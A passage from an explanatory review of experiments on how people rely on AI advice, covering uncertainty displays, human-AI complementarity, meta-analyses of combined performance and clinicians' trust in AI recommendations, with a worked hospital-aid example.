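| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy or discrimination. Marking individual words significantly increased overall agreement with the AI, for both right and wrong answers, possibly because the unshaded words looked reliable. However, a model can give high probabilities to the words in a false statement.

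The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and did fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. But the diagram didn't make people's judgments of reliability more accurate, and it made them less confident in their own answers. The displays differed in how the researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty as well as in how finely they divided it, so the level of detail may not have caused these effects.

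In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a tool that picks out doubtful phrases in a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people used the tool on one answer and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled the support for every sentence as low, medium or high. Participants could make up to five checks on each answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

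| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on text with no error | 0.13 of 5 | 1.75 of 5 |
| Accuracy of judgements after checking | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but the third is not. U-Lens therefore helped people focus their checks on real errors, but there is no clear evidence that it made them better at judging what they checked. The improvement came from the tool's ranking and explanations, which directed people to specific phrases. Mei and colleagues trained the scoring system behind both displays on examples labelled by a stronger model with web access, so developers could not expect the same results from a model's raw probabilities.

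Thirteen participants said the tool pointed out details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. But six worried that moving from one marked phrase to the next could break up their reading, and one admitted to reading the unmarked text less carefully. Errors the tool misses could therefore become harder to catch.

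## When better-placed reliance improves decisions

Marking doubtful advice helps only if people can do better than the AI on the marked cases. This was the last premise of the argument for showing confidence, and a small change to the hospital example shows how much the argument depends on it.

Suppose two doctors, working alone, would each make 70 right decisions for the 100 patients in that example. With the aid, both follow its advice when it shows 90% and decide for themselves when it shows 60%.

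| | Right on the 60 patients marked 90% | Right on the 40 patients marked 60% | Right alone | Right with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 54 | 24 | 78 | – |
| First doctor | 48 | 22 | 70 | 54 + 22 = 76 |
| Second doctor | 40 | 30 | 70 | 54 + 30 = 84 |

The first doctor scores below the aid's 78, so she would do better to follow it every time. The second doctor scores six higher than the aid. The two doctors are equally skilled overall and rely on the aid for the same patients, but 20 of the second doctor's 30 mistakes are among the patients marked 90%, where the aid is usually right, compared with only 12 of the first doctor's. The second doctor and the aid have *complementarity*: they err on different cases, so together they can outperform either one alone.

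A doctor who decides the 40 doubtful cases has to get more than 24 of them right to improve on the aid. That probably requires experience or facts about the patient that the aid lacks.

### Are people better where the AI is unsure?

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the premise directly in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered questions on tasks ranging from reading long texts to spotting deception. On the questions used for the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

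On the questions where the model was least confident, its accuracy fell to 37.7%, but people's fell to 28.4%. Questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, as may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' income task.

The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so software that always picked the correct answer when either had it could have reached roughly 78% accuracy. The actual software chose between the two answers using both the person's and the model's confidence. It reached 69.3%, just 0.4 percentage points above the model alone, partly because the model's confidence was often about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

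Showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy on the low-confidence questions to 38.3%. This exceeded the model's own score by the equivalent of less than one of the 122 questions tested. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

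Many of the questions were difficult even for specialists, and the participants were members of the public. A physician judging the kind of patient she sees every week might do much better. Xu and colleagues also found that the form of help mattered. When software split a question into parts and asked people mainly about the parts on which the model was unsure, their accuracy rose by 25 points on long texts. It did not rise on deception, perhaps because splitting up a conversation hides the pattern that reveals a lie.

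### The pooled evidence

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual scores.

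On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They were therefore like the first doctor, who gets six more decisions right by using the aid but would get eight more right by always following it.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both and more to the kind of task, the division of labour, and how well people and AI each perform alone. That may go too far, because the analysis mostly compares different experiments, which is a weaker test than showing a confidence score to one group and not to another within the same experiment. An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions.

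There is some evidence of such opposite effects. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to identify objects in distorted photographs with help from one of three image classifiers. Showing the classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, which was more accurate than people, but lowered them by 23% with the worst, which was much less accurate than people. The worst classifier also had the least accurate confidence scores, so either its errors or its scores could have caused the harm.

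The relative skill of people and the AI was the strongest influence in the pooled results. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
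|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People's reluctance to change their minds may also explain part of the pattern, because it does little harm when they are usually right but a lot when the AI is. But reluctance alone could not have raised people's accuracy from 81% to 90% on the bird task, so they must have had some ability to recognise which of the AI's answers were better than their own.

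In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. They again found that combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), a shortfall that more capable AI has not so far removed.

That second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments measured how the AI performed alone. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

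Experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than those without, but this may only reflect people following a more accurate AI more often. Experiments in which people and AI did different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. These are associations across studies, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Judging one's own accuracy

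To use a confidence score well, a person has to compare it with their own chance of being right. In the 40 cases where the hospital aid shows 60%, the first doctor would be right in 22 (55%) on her own, and the second in 30 (75%). If the first doctor knew her own figure, she would follow the aid in these cases and make 78 right decisions overall instead of 76. The second doctor would drop from 84 to 78 if she underrated herself and followed the aid.

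*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied this comparison by having people predict incomes from census records. In the first experiment, 94 people stated their confidence before seeing the AI's advice. People whose confidence was a poorer match for their accuracy made more errors, both when the advice was wrong (a correlation of 0.34) and when it was right (0.40). But the researchers counted every wrong final answer as a failure of reliance, so poor ability at the task could explain both the errors and the misplaced confidence.

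A second experiment, without AI, compared ways of correcting people's self-confidence. Asking people why their answer might be wrong made their confidence more accurate, though they found this demanding. Feedback on past answers also did, but inviting people to bet on their answers did not. People who received no help considered their confidence more appropriate than the two successful groups considered theirs, although it was less appropriate.

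In the third experiment, 57 people first made 20 practice predictions. After each, they learned the right answer and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough, and at the end they saw a summary. They and 60 others then judged 20 cases with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence.

The people who had received feedback rejected correct advice less often and were more accurate, but they followed wrong advice about as often as those who had not. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. This reduced their errors when the AI's confidence pointed to the right choice and increased them when it was misleading. Better self-knowledge cannot remove this problem, because even calibrated confidence scores are sometimes high for wrong answers.

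It is less clear that people's decisions improved because they knew their own accuracy. The feedback group was already right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, and the advice did not raise this significantly. Seeing the answers to 20 extra cases could have taught them the task. On the cases where they initially disagreed with the AI, their final accuracy was not significantly better than the other group's.

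#### Deciding whether to let the AI answer

A person can also delegate a case to an AI without seeing its answer first. Gor and colleagues studied this in another part of their trivia tournament, where a moderator read out questions and any human or AI player could interrupt to answer. If a player interrupted with a wrong answer, the team lost points and none of its members could try that question again. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game if they thought it would do more harm than good.

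The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. Together they got 79% of the improvement that perfect foresight would have allowed. But 73% of their decisions came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had lost them points. The exception was a strong team that muted its AI teammates too readily and missed questions the AI could have answered.

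In the rounds where teams did see the AI's suggestions, complementarity was clear.

| Who answered | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Human team before seeing AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of its two AI teammates, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AI answers every time | 77.6% |
| Human team after seeing AI answers | 81.7% |

Teams did better than they would have by always picking the better of the two AI answers. Sometimes they found the right answer when neither they nor the AI had it at first. This result is much better than the pooled average, but the question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI fail in different ways. The players were also experienced and could discuss each answer with their teammates.

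Being good at trivia did not make a team good at using AI. One strong team kept too many of its own wrong answers, while a weak one gave up too many of its right ones. When a team and one AI teammate gave the same wrong answer, the team rejected the other AI teammate's right answer 64.5% of the time. Even experts may therefore need practice in deciding when to defer to AI.

### Experiments with clinicians

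Doctors and nurses have knowledge that most experimental participants lack, but the recent experiments do not show that this knowledge is enough for them to judge when to trust AI. The experiments are also small or highly simplified.

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians in Japan written histories of 20 real patients. An AI system supplied ten possible diagnoses for each patient, and the physicians had three minutes to name up to three of their own. The AI's list included the right diagnosis for half of the patients. To calibrate their trust, ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

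The physicians who answered the extra question diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), but the researchers had planned the study, with ten physicians per group, to detect only a large effect of about 15 points. The question also gave physicians no information, such as the system's past accuracy, to help them judge how far to trust it. They thought the list included the right diagnosis in 151 of 200 judgements, but it did in 100.

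#### Why 54.5% does not show an effect of calibration

In the same study, physicians' own diagnoses were right 54.5% of the time when they correctly judged whether the list included the right diagnosis, and 20.8% of the time when they misjudged it. The cases behind the two figures were very different, so we can't conclude that well-placed trust more than doubled their accuracy.

| Physician's judgement of the list | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis not on the list | Physician's own diagnosis right |
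|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87 | 36 | 67 of 123 (54.5%) |
| Incorrect | 13 | 64 | 16 of 77 (20.8%) |

The list shown to the physician included the right diagnosis in 87 of the 123 cases of well-placed trust, but in only 13 of the 77 cases of misplaced trust. If physicians were right 73% of the time when the list included the diagnosis and 10% of the time when it did not, whatever they thought of the list, they would be right in about 55% of the first group of cases and 21% of the second. These assumed rates reproduce the whole gap in accuracy between the two groups without any effect of trust.

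Physicians may also have judged the list correctly because they already knew the diagnosis. A physician who recognises appendicitis from the history will give the right diagnosis and also see that it is on the list. Sakamoto and colleagues adjusted their analysis for the physician's sex and experience and for how common and typical the disease was, but not for whether the list included the correct diagnosis. The comparison between the two groups of physicians is a better test of the calibration step, and it showed no benefit.

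#### Lower trust without rejection

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Participants read 21 short fictional cases, each with a recommendation presented as coming from an AI. For each one, they accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust, and then learned whether the recommendation was right. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong.

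Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, yet they accepted half of them. They also rejected about one in six of the right ones. Trust scores alone could suggest that clinicians were noticing errors, even though they continued to act on many of them. The averages don't show whether any individual recognised an error and accepted it anyway.

Half of the participants had a limit of 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those missing answers, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones.

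Nurses do not normally make all of the diagnoses in this study, so the results may reveal little about how they use advice in their own work. The researchers drafted the cases with GPT-4 from a 2010 textbook, and one physician reviewed them. Participants gave no answer of their own before seeing the recommendation, so we cannot tell how often the advice changed a decision or whether the clinicians would have done better without it.

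#### Learning from patients' recoveries

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians could discover an AI's error from the outcomes of their own decisions. They decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictional patients with an invented disease, then saw whether the patient recovered. The AI had labelled each patient as either highly or less sensitive to the drug, but the labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

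In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, though the correct rating for both was 50.

The physicians' own decisions may have made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. To notice this, a physician would have to compare treated patients who had different labels. She would also have few untreated "highly sensitive" patients to learn from, about three in 30.

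In the second experiment, 118 physicians assessed a drug that had no effect; 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Overall recovery rates therefore no longer favoured either group, but physicians still rated the drug at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, when the correct rating for both was zero.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the AI. The physicians had no prior knowledge of the disease or the drug, received no other information about the patients, and were not warned that the AI was untested. Doctors who have seen only a few patients often have good reason to follow an established classification. This justifies the physicians' early treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

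### What laboratory tasks leave out

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 (86%) reported favourable results. These results included faster work and user acceptance, and many studies did not follow patients beyond diagnosis, so the 86% does not show how often AI improved care. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions, four defined success by patients' clinical outcomes. Only six of the 57 studies that measured trust compared it with how well the AI performed.

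*Time pressure* probably discourages checking, since extra time spent on one patient leaves less for the next. Strong and colleagues found studies that linked time pressure to over-reliance. Choudhury and colleagues gave only half of their participants a time limit, but that half also saw different cases, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the limit. Checking can also use up the time an AI was supposed to save. Clinicians may have to deal with false alarms, record their reasons, and explain the system's output to colleagues. A measure of reading speed would miss this work.

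Even laboratory studies rarely give participants feedback on which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

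In experiments that gave explanations, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback (*g* = 0.30), and worse when they didn't (*g* = −0.31). The first estimate is uncertain and could be zero. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. These results fit the idea that people need to learn which explanations accompany right answers, but none of the studies randomly varied feedback, so other differences between them could be responsible.

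The kind of feedback matters too. Li and Steyvers told people whether the AI had been right, whereas the physicians in the drug experiments learned only whether a patient had recovered, which did not reveal whether the AI's label was right. Hospitals also mostly provide feedback on how patients fared, often after a delay.

*Responsibility* is hard to reproduce in an experiment that pays a bonus of a few cents. Strong and colleagues found that the studies that discussed responsibility widely agreed that clinicians remain responsible for decisions made with AI, but found little research on how this affects their behaviour. It could make a physician check advice more carefully, but it could also make her follow advice she doubts if she expects more blame for overriding a right recommendation than for accepting a wrong one.

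Laboratory tasks may also underestimate what people can add. In the income task, participants had no information about the person that the AI lacked. A physician can examine the patient, ask another question or call a relative, and what she learns may help her improve on the aid's doubtful advice. An experiment with written cases removes much of this advantage.

*Repeated use* could make decisions better or worse. In Gor and colleagues' study, teams got better at choosing between two conflicting AI answers over a few hours of play, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. But over years, clinicians might lose skills they no longer practise. Strong and colleagues found that researchers had raised this possibility but had not systematically followed clinicians over time to test it. If long use of the aid reduced the second doctor's right decisions on the 40 doubtful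 patients from 30 to 22, her result with the aid would fall from 84 to 76, even though the aid's accuracy and her rule for using it had stayed the same.
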